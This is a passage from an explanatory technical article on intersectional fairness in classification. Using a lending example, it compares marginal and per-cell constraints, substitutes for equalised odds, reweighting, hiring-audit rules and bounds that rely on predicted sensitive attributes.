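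The *MIFair* experiments cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal overall accuracy, but not equalised odds. On the Adult data, with eight groups formed from sex, race and relationship status, a strong enough penalty brought every pair of groups within 0.2 of each other, which is a loose tolerance. Equal opportunity needed a penalty about 80 times as strong as demographic parity did. Equal opportunity uses only the people with high incomes, about a quarter of the dataset, and the results were weakest for the non-white groups, which had the fewest high-income people.

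## When is it enough to treat the attributes one at a time?

The most common simplification is to constrain only the marginal groups. This reduces the lender's independent equalities from 58 to 14, and each group is much larger than a cell. If every cell has 100 repayers, each race has 600 and each sex has 1,500, so the estimated true positive rate for a race is about 2.4 times as precise as for a cell.

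When the attributes are treated one at a time, the marginal groups' rates can match even though the cells' rates don't, as with the lender that approves only Black men and white women. Whether the simplification is acceptable depends on how well the marginal rates predict the cells' rates.

### When the cells' rates follow exactly

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, give conditions under which they follow exactly. They measure unfairness by the ratio between two groups' rates, as differential fairness does. Applied to true positive rates, the conditions are:

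1. The sensitive attributes are independent of each other among repayers. For example, the share of women is the same in every age band.
2. The attributes are also independent among the repayers whom the lender approves.

By Bayes' rule, a cell's true positive rate is the overall rate times the cell's share of approved repayers, divided by its share of all repayers. Under the two conditions, each share is a product of the shares for the separate attributes, so the rate splits into one factor per attribute:

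TPR(older women) = TPR × [TPR(women) / TPR] × [TPR(older) / TPR]

The largest ratio between two cells is then the product of the largest ratios for each attribute.

Both examples in the table have only two age bands and 100 repayers in each cell, so the first condition holds in both. The second uses the rates from a counterexample by Molina and Loiseau.

| | Conditions hold | Second condition fails |
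|---|---|---|
| Older women approved (of 100) | 54 | 25 |
| Younger women approved (of 100) | 66 | 75 |
| Older men approved (of 100) | 72 | 75 |
| Younger men approved (of 100) | 88 | 25 |
| Rates for women and men | 60%, 80% | 50%, 50% |
| Rates for older and younger people | 63%, 77% | 50%, 50% |
| Largest ratio between cells, predicted from the marginal rates | 1.63 | 1 |
| Largest actual ratio between cells | 1.63 | 3 |

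In the first example, women are 43% of the approved repayers and older people are 45%. Older women are 19%, which is the product of the two, so the second condition holds. In the second example, older women would be 25% of the approved repayers if the condition held, but they are 12.5%. The marginal rates are equal, yet the lender approves two of the cells three times as often as the other two.

Even when both conditions hold, small marginal disparities multiply. Suppose the lender just meets the 80% rule for each of sex, race and age, so that the largest ratio between approval rates is 1.25 for each attribute. The largest ratio between cells is then 1.25³, or about 1.95, so the worst-treated cell's approval rate is about half the best-treated cell's. To keep the ratio between cells within 1.25, the lender would have to keep the ratio for each attribute within about 1.08.

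The result also works for only one decision at a time. In the first example, older women are 3.8 times as likely to be refused as younger men, but the marginal rates predict a ratio of 3.2. The attributes are independent among approved repayers and not among refused ones. Molina and Loiseau's main theorem assumes independence for every prediction, which is very restrictive when there are only two. Let p be the overall approval rate, x the rate for women and z the rate for older people. The theorem would give older women an approval rate of xz/p and a refusal rate of (1 − x)(1 − z)/(1 − p). These must add up to 1, which simplifies to

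(x − p)(z − p) = 0

At most one of the two attributes can then affect the rate. Molina and Loiseau concede that their conditions almost never hold by chance. In an appendix, they describe a version for approvals alone, which is more useful.

The theorem covers demographic parity, and the appendix extends it to equal opportunity by considering only people whose true outcome is 1. The same argument works for defaulters. For equalised odds, the lender therefore needs the two conditions to hold among repayers and again among defaulters. Independence in the whole pool of applicants doesn't guarantee this, because sex and age may both affect who repays.

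### A bound for when the conditions fail

For the general case, Molina and Loiseau prove a bound that covers most people but not all. Take a decision at random, in proportion to how often the lender makes it, and then two random people who received it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the ratio between their cells' rates for that decision is at most

(the sum of the largest log ratios for each attribute) + 2√2 × s / √δ

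where s measures how far the independence conditions are from holding:

s = (σ₁^(2/3) + σ₂^(2/3))^(3/2)

To find σ₁, the lender divides each cell's share of people by the share it would have if the attributes were independent, takes the logarithm, and calculates the standard deviation across people. For σ₂, it does the same using shares among people who received the same decision. Both are zero when the conditions hold. Like the exact result, the bound is about demographic parity. It also applies to true positive rates if the lender calculates everything using only repayers, and to false positive rates if it uses only defaulters.

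The bound is very loose. In the second example above, where s is 0.48, the bound with δ = 0.1 allows one cell's rate to be about 70 times another's, although the real maximum is 3. The bound can also fail to cover small groups. A cell with 5% of the people who received each decision appears in just under 10% of the pairs, so with δ = 0.1 the bound guarantees nothing about it.

Molina and Loiseau defend this by arguing that a program that discriminates against one person in 1,000 is fair to an extent. They also show that their measure can detect changes that Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted measure misses. In their example, one group has 1% of the population and 990 others have 0.1% each. At first, a classifier approves everyone in the large group and half the people in each small group. Then it switches to approving everyone in half of the small groups and nobody in the other half. The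 size-weighted violation is 0.005 both times, even though the small groups' approval rates were half a percentage point from the average before the switch and are about 50 points from it afterwards. This is an advantage, but the bound still doesn't cover people in cells that are too small.

### Approximating the cells from the marginal groups

The more practical proposal is to drop the second term of the bound and use the sum of the marginal log ratios as an estimate. This needs data only on marginal groups, but it can stay wrong however much data the lender has. Molina and Loiseau therefore merge attributes where the data allow it:

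1. Start with each attribute on its own.
2. Consider every pair that could merge into a single attribute, such as sex and race into "Black women", "white men" and so on. Rule out any merger that leaves a combination without people who received each decision.
3. Make the merger that gives the smallest s, and repeat until no merger is possible.

With enough data, the procedure merges everything and the estimate approaches the true unfairness across cells.

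They tested this on 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census, with a random forest that predicts poverty. They chose 12 sets of eight attributes, including sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home, and took the values from the full dataset as the true values. In samples of 100 to 2,000 people, the sum of the marginal log ratios was reasonably close to the true value on average. Merging attributes improved this estimate. Smoothed estimates for every cell did badly because, even with 2,000 people, they depended almost entirely on the added constants.

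This result is encouraging, but it comes from one census and one prediction task, and the test used demographic parity rather than equalised odds. The approximation can also fail completely. Molina and Loiseau generated artificial populations with ten binary attributes and a random rate in each cell. Each marginal rate is then an average over 512 cells and is close to one half, so the approximation is close to zero however unequal the cells are.

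### Fixing one attribute can harm another

Many developers constrain only one attribute. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), Chen, Sarro and colleagues tested how this affects the other attributes. They applied 11 fairness methods to five datasets about income, reoffending, credit default and healthcare use, each with two binary sensitive attributes. They used four types of model and repeated every experiment 20 times. They measured gaps in approval rates, gaps in true positive rates, and the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

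Improving fairness for one attribute worsened it for the other in 57.5% of scenarios. A method with no systematic effect on the second attribute would still slightly worsen fairness for that attribute about half the time, so the stronger evidence is that the harm was statistically significant and large in 29.1% of scenarios.

One of the methods, reject option classification, shows how this happens. It changes decisions the model is unsure about in favour of the disadvantaged group. Many of the lender's uncertain cases are non-white men and white women, who each belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. If the lender applies the method to sex, it refuses more of these men and approves more of these women, which widens the gap between races.

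Chen and colleagues also found that the methods caused less harm in datasets where the two attributes were more positively correlated (a rank correlation of −0.64 over ten tasks). This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because the correlations between attributes ranged only from −0.07 to 0.10. Two healthcare datasets also had nearly the same correlation, yet the methods caused harm in 64% to 74% of scenarios on one and 49% to 52% on the other.

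They then had each method handle both attributes together and measured the gaps across the four cells. The table shows seven of the methods:

| Method | Worsened the other attribute | Improved fairness across cells | Average change in the cells' TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 29.2% | 98.3% | −29.2% |
| FairMask | 50.0% | 93.3% | −32.0% |
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 90.0% | −22.8% |
| Equalised odds post-processing | 22.5% | 85.0% | −17.2% |
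| Fair-SMOTE | 88.3% | 56.7% | −14.9% |
| Meta fair classifier | 81.7% | 28.3% | +66.0% |
| Reject option classification | 85.0% | 6.7% | +39.8% |

The post-processing method, the linear programme from Hardt and colleagues, did the least harm to the other attribute and doesn't need the training data. MAAT trains a separate fairness model for each attribute and combines these with a model trained for accuracy. It improved fairness across cells in the most scenarios, which suggests that treating attributes separately can help the cells as long as no attribute is left out.

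Handling both attributes reduced accuracy by 2.4% on average, compared with 2.1% for one. The average loss in F1-score rose more, from 0.8% to 1.7%. F1-score combines precision and recall and is more informative than accuracy when one outcome is rare. Chen and colleagues conclude that measuring accuracy alone hides the performance lost by handling a second attribute. But most of the increase in F1 loss comes from a single method, Prejudice Remover, whose loss rose from 3.4% to 10.4%. Without it, the average would rise only from 0.6% to 0.9%.

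These experiments are a good argument against ignoring an attribute. They don't settle whether marginal constraints on every attribute are enough, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare these with constraints on cells. Two binary attributes also give only four cells, most of them fairly large.

Later comparisons have mainly looked for better methods. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) relabel some advantaged people with good outcomes as disadvantaged in the training data, until the attribute no longer correlates with the outcome. On ten tasks, their method reduced the gap between cells in approval rates by 50.3% and in true positive rates by 29.5%. Averaged over three fairness measures, it beat existing methods by more than ten percentage points. *FairRF* (2026) uses FairHOME as its benchmark for intersectional fairness because FairHOME outperformed the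 alternatives in earlier work. *FairSelect* (2026) tests combinations of methods, which gave larger average improvements than single methods on artificial data. In a clinical task, however, some combinations improved both fairness and performance while others were useless or harmful, so a lender can't rely on a ranking from other people's datasets.

### An algorithm for overlapping groups

If the lender constrains only marginal groups, it needs a training method that can handle overlap, since every applicant belongs to three of them. Yang and colleagues' GroupFair does this by extending Agarwal and colleagues' method. The penalty for an error includes an adjustment for each group the applicant belongs to, divided by that group's share of the population. A Black woman over 60 gets one adjustment for race, one for sex and one for age. The most accurate fair classifier can therefore treat each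 of the 30 cells differently, even though the constraints cover only 10 groups. But the lender can't adjust one cell independently of the others. If it approves only Black men and white women, no marginal constraint is violated, so every adjustment stays at zero and the algorithm changes nothing.

One version of GroupFair retrains a classifier in every round, as Agarwal and colleagues do. The other estimates once how likely each applicant is to repay, and then recalculates only the decision rule. For both, the guarantee on new data depends on the size of the smallest constrained group. If the smallest racial group is 10% of applicants and the smallest cell is 1%, constraining only marginal groups makes the main error term about a third as large.

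The theory covers any criterion that is linear in the groups' error counts, which includes both halves of equalised odds, but the experiments enforce only demographic parity. On four datasets with binary attributes, both versions gave a much better trade-off on marginal groups than adding a simple penalty to the loss. The version that estimates probabilities once took 8.5 seconds on the Adult data, while the one that retrains took 424 seconds, but the faster version seemed to violate the constraints more often on new data.

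Yang and colleagues also tested groups that need not specify every attribute, with constraints weighted by group size. Their method, GroupFair, did about as well as Kearns and colleagues' method. It was up to 95 times as fast on a law school dataset, but only about three times as fast on Adult. When they tested marginal constraints, they measured fairness only across marginal groups, so those experiments don't show how fair the results were across the cells.

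### Penalising single attributes and combinations together

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, enforce demographic parity with a penalty that covers both marginal groups and cells. The penalty uses distance covariance, which compares how far apart people's predictions are with how far apart their attributes are, and is zero only if predictions and attributes are independent. It works for continuous attributes, so a lender wouldn't have to divide age into bands.

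They consider three versions for several attributes:

- **Separate:** Add up the distance covariances between the predictions and each attribute. This penalises only marginal unfairness.
- **Joint:** Measure all the dependence among the predictions and the attributes. This includes dependence that no change to the predictions can remove, for instance between age and ethnicity, so training can become unstable when the penalty is strong.
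- **Concatenated:** Put each person's attributes into a single list and measure the dependence between that list and the predictions. Lee and colleagues prove that this equals the separate version plus one extra term for combinations.

The COMPAS experiment used sex, four ethnic categories and exact age as the sensitive attributes. Without a penalty, differences between cells accounted for 25% of the variance in predictions. The concatenated penalty reduced this to 9%, while accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2%. The joint penalty reduced it to 10%, with an accuracy of 64.6%. Some disparities remained among the very young and the old, probably because there was little data on them. Only 71 of the roughly 5,000 people in the training data were over 65.

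The second dataset had 100,000 French motor insurance policies, with sex and ten regions as the sensitive attributes. The model predicted the number of claims without using either attribute. The concatenated penalty reduced the variance between cells from 8.1% to 0.6% of the total, and the prediction error (Poisson deviance) rose by less than 1%.

These results show that a penalty can reduce unfairness across cells without a separate constraint for each one. They don't show that the term for combinations is necessary, because Lee and colleagues rejected the separate version on theoretical grounds without testing it. The lender could adapt the method to equalised odds by applying the penalty separately to repayers and defaulters, but each penalty would then have less data. Lee and colleagues leave other criteria to future work.

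### Checking the cells afterwards

Marginal constraints are easiest to defend when the cells are too small to constrain reliably, the lender constrains every attribute at once, and there is no sign that the attributes interact. The tolerance for each attribute should be stricter than the one the lender would accept between cells, because the disparities can add up. If the cells are large enough to estimate well, there is little reason to leave them unconstrained, except that equalising them might reduce accuracy.

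After training, the lender should compare each cell's two error rates with the rates that the marginal groups predict, using data it didn't train on. Suppose the formula predicts a true positive rate of 62% for Black women over 60, but the lender approves only 48% of the 60 repayers in that cell. The difference is 2.2 standard deviations. That would be suspicious if the lender had chosen this cell in advance, but among 30 cells, at least one difference this large would occur by chance more than half the time. With 240 repayers, the same difference would be 4.5 standard deviations, which chance would be very unlikely to explain.

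If most cells are too small for this, the lender can check the 31 groups defined by two attributes, such as Black women or women over 60. These groups are larger, and checking them would reveal any interaction between two attributes, but not one that appears only when all three combine.

Alternatively, the lender can keep the cells in training but ignore gaps that could easily be noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes SAFER, a method that does roughly this by penalising a cell mainly for the part of its gap that exceeds a threshold based on a significance test. The training step treats the threshold as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the penalty by making the estimates look more uncertain instead of closing the gap. In experiments with small cells, SAFER gave a better trade-off between fairness and performance than the methods it was compared with, and it reduced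 performance only slightly when there was no clear unfairness to correct. But it can't protect a cell when the evidence of unfair treatment is too uncertain to detect.

If the check finds that only sex and race interact, the lender can treat them as one attribute with ten values and keep age separate, instead of constraining all 30 cells. This takes 22 independent equalities, and the ten sex-race groups are on average three times as large as the cells.

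## When is a simpler criterion used instead of equalised odds?

The lender can also keep all 30 cells and apply a simpler criterion than equalised odds to them. It may choose to do this because one kind of error matters more than the other, or it may have to because it doesn't know the true outcomes or the sensitive attributes.

### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every cell and ignores false positive rates. With 30 cells, this takes 29 independent equalities instead of 58, and the lender needs data only on repayers. If a tenth of the people in a cell default, the lender has nine times as many people for estimating the true positive rate as for estimating the false positive rate. When the positive outcome is rare, as in Herlihy and colleagues' hospital data, the true positive rate is the harder of the two to estimate, and equal opportunity still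 requires it to be equal across cells.

It can also cost much less accuracy. Take the earlier example with one hard-to-predict cell that contains 2% of the applicants.

| | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other cells (FPR, TPR) | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| Small cell (FPR, TPR) | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.77, 0.90) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| Overall accuracy | 89.6% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

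To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender approves everyone in the small cell who is predicted to repay, plus a random two thirds of the others in that cell. Decisions in other cells don't have to change.

In the same example, the lender satisfies equal opportunity but approves 77% of the small cell's defaulters, compared with 10% elsewhere. If a bad loan costs only the lender money, people in the small cell may not object. But if defaulting ruins a borrower's credit record, the small cell's defaulters are harmed far more often than defaulters elsewhere, and equal opportunity doesn't measure this difference.

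The effect of equal opportunity also depends on which outcome counts as positive. ProPublica complained that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend. If "positive" means reoffending, equal opportunity places no limit on that error.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every cell. It also takes 29 equalities, but the lender can check it without knowing who repays, and can use every applicant in a cell to estimate that cell's approval rate.

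When base rates differ, enforcing demographic parity pushes a useful classifier away from equalised odds. Suppose a lender has two cells of 1,000 applicants, in which 60% and 40% repay, and its classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both. The classifier approves 560 people in the first cell and 440 in the second. To approve 500 in each, the lender refuses 60 of the approved applicants in the first cell, chosen at random, and approves 60 of the refused applicants in the second, also chosen at random.

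| | First cell, before | First cell, after | Second cell, before | Second cell, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 560 | 500 | 440 | 500 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 18% | 20% | 29% |

Both error rates now differ by 11 percentage points between the groups, and the number of mistakes rises from 400 to about 486. Choosing the 60 people by score instead of at random would reduce mistakes, but it could not make both error rates equal again unless the classifier became useless.

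Even when base rates are the same, demographic parity doesn't guarantee equalised odds. If half the people in each cell repay, a lender could approve 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in one cell, and 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in another. It would approve half of each cell, which satisfies demographic parity but not equalised odds.

Approval rates can still prove that a lender violates equalised odds. If neither error rate differs by more than α between two cells, then

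difference in approval rates ≤ α + |p₁ − p₂|

where p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. Suppose a lender approves 50% of one cell and 30% of another, and an auditor knows that the repayment rates differ by at most 10 points. At least one error rate must then differ by 10 points or more. The auditor can establish this without seeing any individual outcomes, but can't use approval rates to show that the lender complies.

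Demographic parity may also work better for some purposes, as it did in reducing stereotyped answers in Choi and colleagues' language-model experiments.

### Equalised correlations

Because training under equalised odds is so hard, Woodworth and colleagues proposed a weaker condition for linear scores. It uses covariance, written σ, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For a score R, an attribute A and an outcome Y, equalised correlations requires

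σ_RA × σ_Y² = σ_RY × σ_YA

where σ_Y² is the variance of the outcome.

The condition follows from dividing the covariance between score and attribute into two parts. If older people repay more often, any useful score will be higher for older people on average. With a yes-or-no outcome, this part of the covariance is σ_RY × σ_YA / σ_Y². The other part is the covariance that remains among people with the same outcome:

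σ_RA = σ_RY × σ_YA / σ_Y² + [P(repay) × cov(R, A | repay) + P(default) × cov(R, A | default)]

Under equalised odds, the score and the attribute are independent among repayers and among defaulters, so the part in square brackets is zero. Multiplying what is left by σ_Y² gives equalised correlations.

A linear score is a weighted sum of features, R = Σ w_i Z_i, so its covariances are weighted sums too. The condition becomes

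Σ w_i × (σ_ZᵢA × σ_Y² − σ_ZᵢY × σ_YA) = 0

This is one linear equation in the weights. Finding the best score that satisfies it is a convex problem for any convex loss, so standard software can generally solve it.

Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for linear scores, equalised correlations are equivalent to equalised odds when the features, attribute and outcome are jointly Gaussian, that is, when they follow a multidimensional bell curve. In that case, the fair score with the lowest squared error is itself linear. But repayment is a yes-or-no outcome, so it cannot be Gaussian. The lender can still reject a score that violates equalised correlations, because it also violates equalised odds, but satisfying equalised correlations does not guarantee equalised odds.

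With squared error, the lender can also train an ordinary linear score R̂ first and correct it afterwards:

R* = R̂ − k × (A − R̂ × σ_YA / σ_Y²)

Here all variables have mean zero, and k is a constant computed from their covariances. This gives the same score as imposing the condition during training.

The correction works well in the earlier example where age predicts repayment slightly better than savings does. If each variable is coded as 1 or −1, the best linear score is about 0.67 × age + 0.32 × savings. The correction removes the age term and leaves 0.80 × savings. Approving everyone with a positive score then matches the decisions of the fair classifier in that example.

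However, opposite gaps can cancel. Suppose half the applicants are women and half of each sex repay. Women who repay score 0.8 on average and women who default score 0.2, while the averages for men are 0.6 and 0.4. Women score 0.2 higher than men among repayers and 0.2 lower among defaulters, so the two covariances add up to zero and equalised correlations holds, even though the score separates repayers from defaulters much better among women.

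### Equalised correlations for several attributes

The original definition treats the attribute as a single number, which makes no sense for race. A natural extension is to give each cell its own variable, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, and impose the condition on every variable. With 30 cells this takes 29 independent equations. For cell g, the equation simplifies to

P(repays, in g) × D(g, repay) + P(defaults, in g) × D(g, default) = 0

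where D is the cell's average score minus the average for everyone with the same outcome. A cell whose repayers score too low can therefore still pass if its defaulters score too high.

Requiring every D to be zero removes this loophole. It takes 58 equations, all still linear, and makes the average score among repayers equal across cells, and likewise the average score among defaulters. These averages are soft rates, so the lender's actual decisions may still differ across cells.

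A linear score with 20 weights usually cannot satisfy 29 such equations unless it gives everybody the same score. The lender would have to add features, allow a tolerance or use marginal groups, which need only 7 equations. Adding the cells as features would provide enough weights, but the score would then depend directly on race and sex.

### Worst-group loss

Another approach drops equality and tries to make the worst-served cell as well off as possible:

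minimise over classifiers: the largest L_g over all cells g

where L_g is the average loss in cell g. A common way to train such a classifier is to give each cell a weight and keep raising the weights of the cells with the highest losses. The lender doesn't have to compare pairs of cells or choose a tolerance.

Minimising worst-group loss avoids much of the levelling down that equality can cause. In the example with the 2% cell, equalised odds made the other cells worse off and left the small cell's error rate at 30%. A lender minimising worst-group loss has no reason to make that change, but the criterion doesn't rule it out either, because the worst cell's loss stays the same. The lender should therefore choose the classifier with the lowest average loss among those that do equally well for the worst cell.

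The guarantee this gives about equalised odds depends on how the lender measures loss. Suppose it calculates separate error rates for repayers and defaulters in every cell, and the highest of these 60 rates is e. Every true positive rate then lies between 1 − e and 1, and every false positive rate between 0 and e, so neither rate can differ between cells by more than e. If e is 0.05, the classifier satisfies equalised odds with a tolerance of 0.05, but an e of 0.30 gives only a weak guarantee because the differences could be as large as 0.30.

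If the lender counts all errors in a cell together, two cells can have the same loss but very different true and false positive rates. Suppose half the people in each cell repay. In one cell the lender approves 60% of repayers and no defaulters, and in another it approves all repayers and 40% of defaulters. Both cells have an error rate of 20%, but their true positive rates differ by 40 percentage points, and so do their false positive rates.

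Training may also neglect a cell whose error rate could fall from 25% to 10% because it concentrates on another whose error rate stays at 30% whatever the lender does. The lender could instead measure how far each cell's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss for that cell, but it would have very little data for estimating that minimum in small cells.

### Reweighting the training data

FairBalance, the method that Yu and colleagues developed, changes the training data and leaves the training method alone. Each person in cell a with outcome y gets the weight

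w(a, y) = (number of people in a) / (number of people in a with outcome y)

If 80 of the 100 people in a cell repay, each repayer gets a weight of 1.25 and each defaulter a weight of 5. Repayers and defaulters then each have a total weight of 100. The weights balance every cell in this way, so the model no longer learns that some cells repay more often than others.

Yu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a logistic regression can equalise soft rates across cells only if the weighted ratio of repayers to defaulters is the same in every cell. Making this ratio exactly 1:1 gives a further guarantee. Logistic regression with a constant term makes the weighted prediction errors add up to zero. If they also add up to zero within each cell, then in every cell

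average score of repayers + average score of defaulters = 1

This criterion isn't equalised odds, because the sums can be equal even when the rates differ. The guarantee also applies only to the training data, and a model with one term for sex and one for race may not balance the errors in each combination of sex and race.

They tested logistic regression on eight datasets, splitting each into training and test data 30 times. The table shows the median accuracy and median gap in true positive rates on the test data for the four datasets with two sensitive attributes. Reweighing is an older method that gives every cell the overall ratio of outcomes instead of 1:1.

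| Dataset | No weights | FairBalance | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 85%, 0.19 | 81%, 0.08 | 84%, 0.17 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 67%, 0.23 | 66%, 0.07 | 67%, 0.11 |
| German credit | 76%, 0.25 | 72%, 0.21 | 75%, 0.12 |
| Credit card default | 81%, 0.04 | 69%, 0.17 | 81%, 0.01 |

FairBalance did well on Adult and COMPAS. It also ran almost as quickly as ordinary training, taking 1.2 seconds on Adult, against 143 seconds for a method that creates artificial records. But on the credit card data, the task most like the lender's, accuracy fell by 12 points and the gap in true positive rates quadrupled, while the gap in soft rates fell from 0.08 to 0.02.

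This is probably because most clients in that dataset don't default. Without weights, the model can predict "no default" for nearly everyone, so the gap between groups can only be small. Balancing the outcomes brings many more people close to the threshold, where small differences in scores change decisions. Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance overall because it did best on their measure of summed soft rates. A lender that cares about actual decisions should also try reweighing.

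The experiments had at most four cells. With 30 cells, some weights could become extreme. For example, the only defaulter in a cell of 100 people would get a weight of 100.

### Auditing without outcomes

Employers, like lenders, rarely learn the outcomes of the people they reject, so audits of hiring software often compare selection rates across groups, which amounts to checking demographic parity.

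New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculation. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share, which gives the group's impact ratio. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

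Auditors must do this for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category and for every combination of the two, which makes 14 cells in the rule's examples. Employers must publish the results, but the rule doesn't set a minimum ratio.

The first example has 2,571 applicants. Every sex and every racial category has an impact ratio of at least 0.84, but the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789, just below the 80% rule's threshold of 0.8. There were 17 women in this group, and 7 were selected. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

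An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In this example, the 17 women and two other groups are below that threshold. The auditor must justify the omission, and the published results must still include the group's size and selection rate.

However, a percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to study. The rule's second example has only 168 applicants, and the auditor must calculate ratios for two cells of four people each, because each cell is 2.4% of the data. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, because it is only 1.9%.

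### Disparities hidden by pooling jobs

An auditor who combines different jobs can miss disparities, even with a detailed list of groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants played online games designed by the company pymetrics, whose models used the results to recommend whom to consider. The study tested for adverse impact, defined as an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference.

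Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so there is no adverse impact. When the researchers analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. The figures include a correction for testing hundreds of positions.

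Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The disparity disappears when averaging across the two types of job, just as it does for the lender that approves only Black men and white women, with type of job in place of sex.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend auditing each position separately. They point out that New York's worked example uses data from several employers and appears to merge it into one table. Their own main analysis covers only race, so it doesn't show how the models treated Black women. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Splitting the data by both position and cell would leave little in each cell, because the average position received 2,404 applications, fewer than 90 of them from people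 who reported being Black.

The study also can't show whether equalised odds held, because the researchers had no measure of how suitable the applicants were. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

### Predicting missing attributes

Sometimes the lender knows who repaid but not their race or sex. It can train a model to predict the missing attribute, using other data that include it, and then compare error rates between the predicted groups. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) calculates how large the gap in error rates between the actual groups could be.

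Their bound is simplest when the model mistakes as many men for women as women for men. For true positive rates it is

true gap ≤ measured gap + u × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂)

where u is the share of all applicants whom the model misclassifies in each direction. The shares r₁ and r₂ are the repayers predicted to be women and the repayers predicted to be men, each divided by all applicants. For false positive rates, the lender uses defaulters instead.

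Suppose the model predicts that half the applicants are women, half of each predicted group repays, and u is 1%. Then r₁ and r₂ are both 0.25, and the second term is 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. If the measured gap is 0.03 in women's favour, the true gap could be as large as 0.11.

In the worst case, all the misclassified people are repayers, and the lender approves every woman mistaken for a man and refuses every man mistaken for a woman. Misclassified people make up 4% of the repayers in each predicted group, so correcting the group labels raises the approval rate among women who repay by 4 points and lowers the rate among men who repay by 4.

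The bound requires the attribute model to be fairly accurate, by a measure the lender can check from its own data. Bharti and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that the true gap can reach it in some populations.

Equalising error rates between the predicted groups minimises the worst-case gap only when the mistakes in predicting people's groups are balanced. In one simulation, the model that predicted groups assigned 4% of people to the wrong group, all in the same direction. Equalising the predicted groups' rates then raised the worst-case gap in false positive rates above that of the original classifier. The researchers instead propose a linear programme that sets the predicted groups' rates slightly apart to allow for the imbalance.

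They tested the method on a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays, with a classifier that detects abnormalities and a second model that predicts the patient's sex with an error rate of 2.3%. The method reduced the worst-case gap in true positive rates from about 0.10 to 0.06, with a small increase in prediction errors. The dataset also records each patient's actual sex, which showed that the true gaps were smaller when they simply equalised rates between the predicted groups. The method therefore gives a better guarantee on the worst-case gap, but the true gap isn't always smaller than with the simpler approach.

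The paper considers only one attribute with two values. Applying the formula to one cell against everyone else suggests that small cells would be very difficult. If half of all applicants repay, the cell's repayers are 1% of applicants, and the model misclassifies 0.1% of applicants in each direction, the second term is 0.10. Real models are likely to make more mistakes. A model that predicts sex, race and age band correctly 95% of the time each, with independent mistakes, puts only 86% of people in the right cell.

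### Choosing a substitute

| Circumstance | Substitute | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing repayers is the error that matters most | Equal opportunity | Any limit on differences in false positive rates |
| Nobody knows the outcomes of rejected applicants | Demographic parity, or a comparison of selection rates | The distinction between unequal errors and unequal base rates |
| The lender uses a linear score and needs a problem it can solve quickly | Equalised correlations | Protection against opposite gaps that cancel, and against unequal decisions |
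| Equality would make most cells worse off and none better off | Worst-group loss | Equality between cells that do better than the worst one |
| The training method accepts weights but not constraints | FairBalance or reweighing | A guarantee for either error rate, and sometimes accuracy |
| The sensitive attribute is missing but predictable | Worst-case bounds using predicted groups | Precision, especially for small cells |
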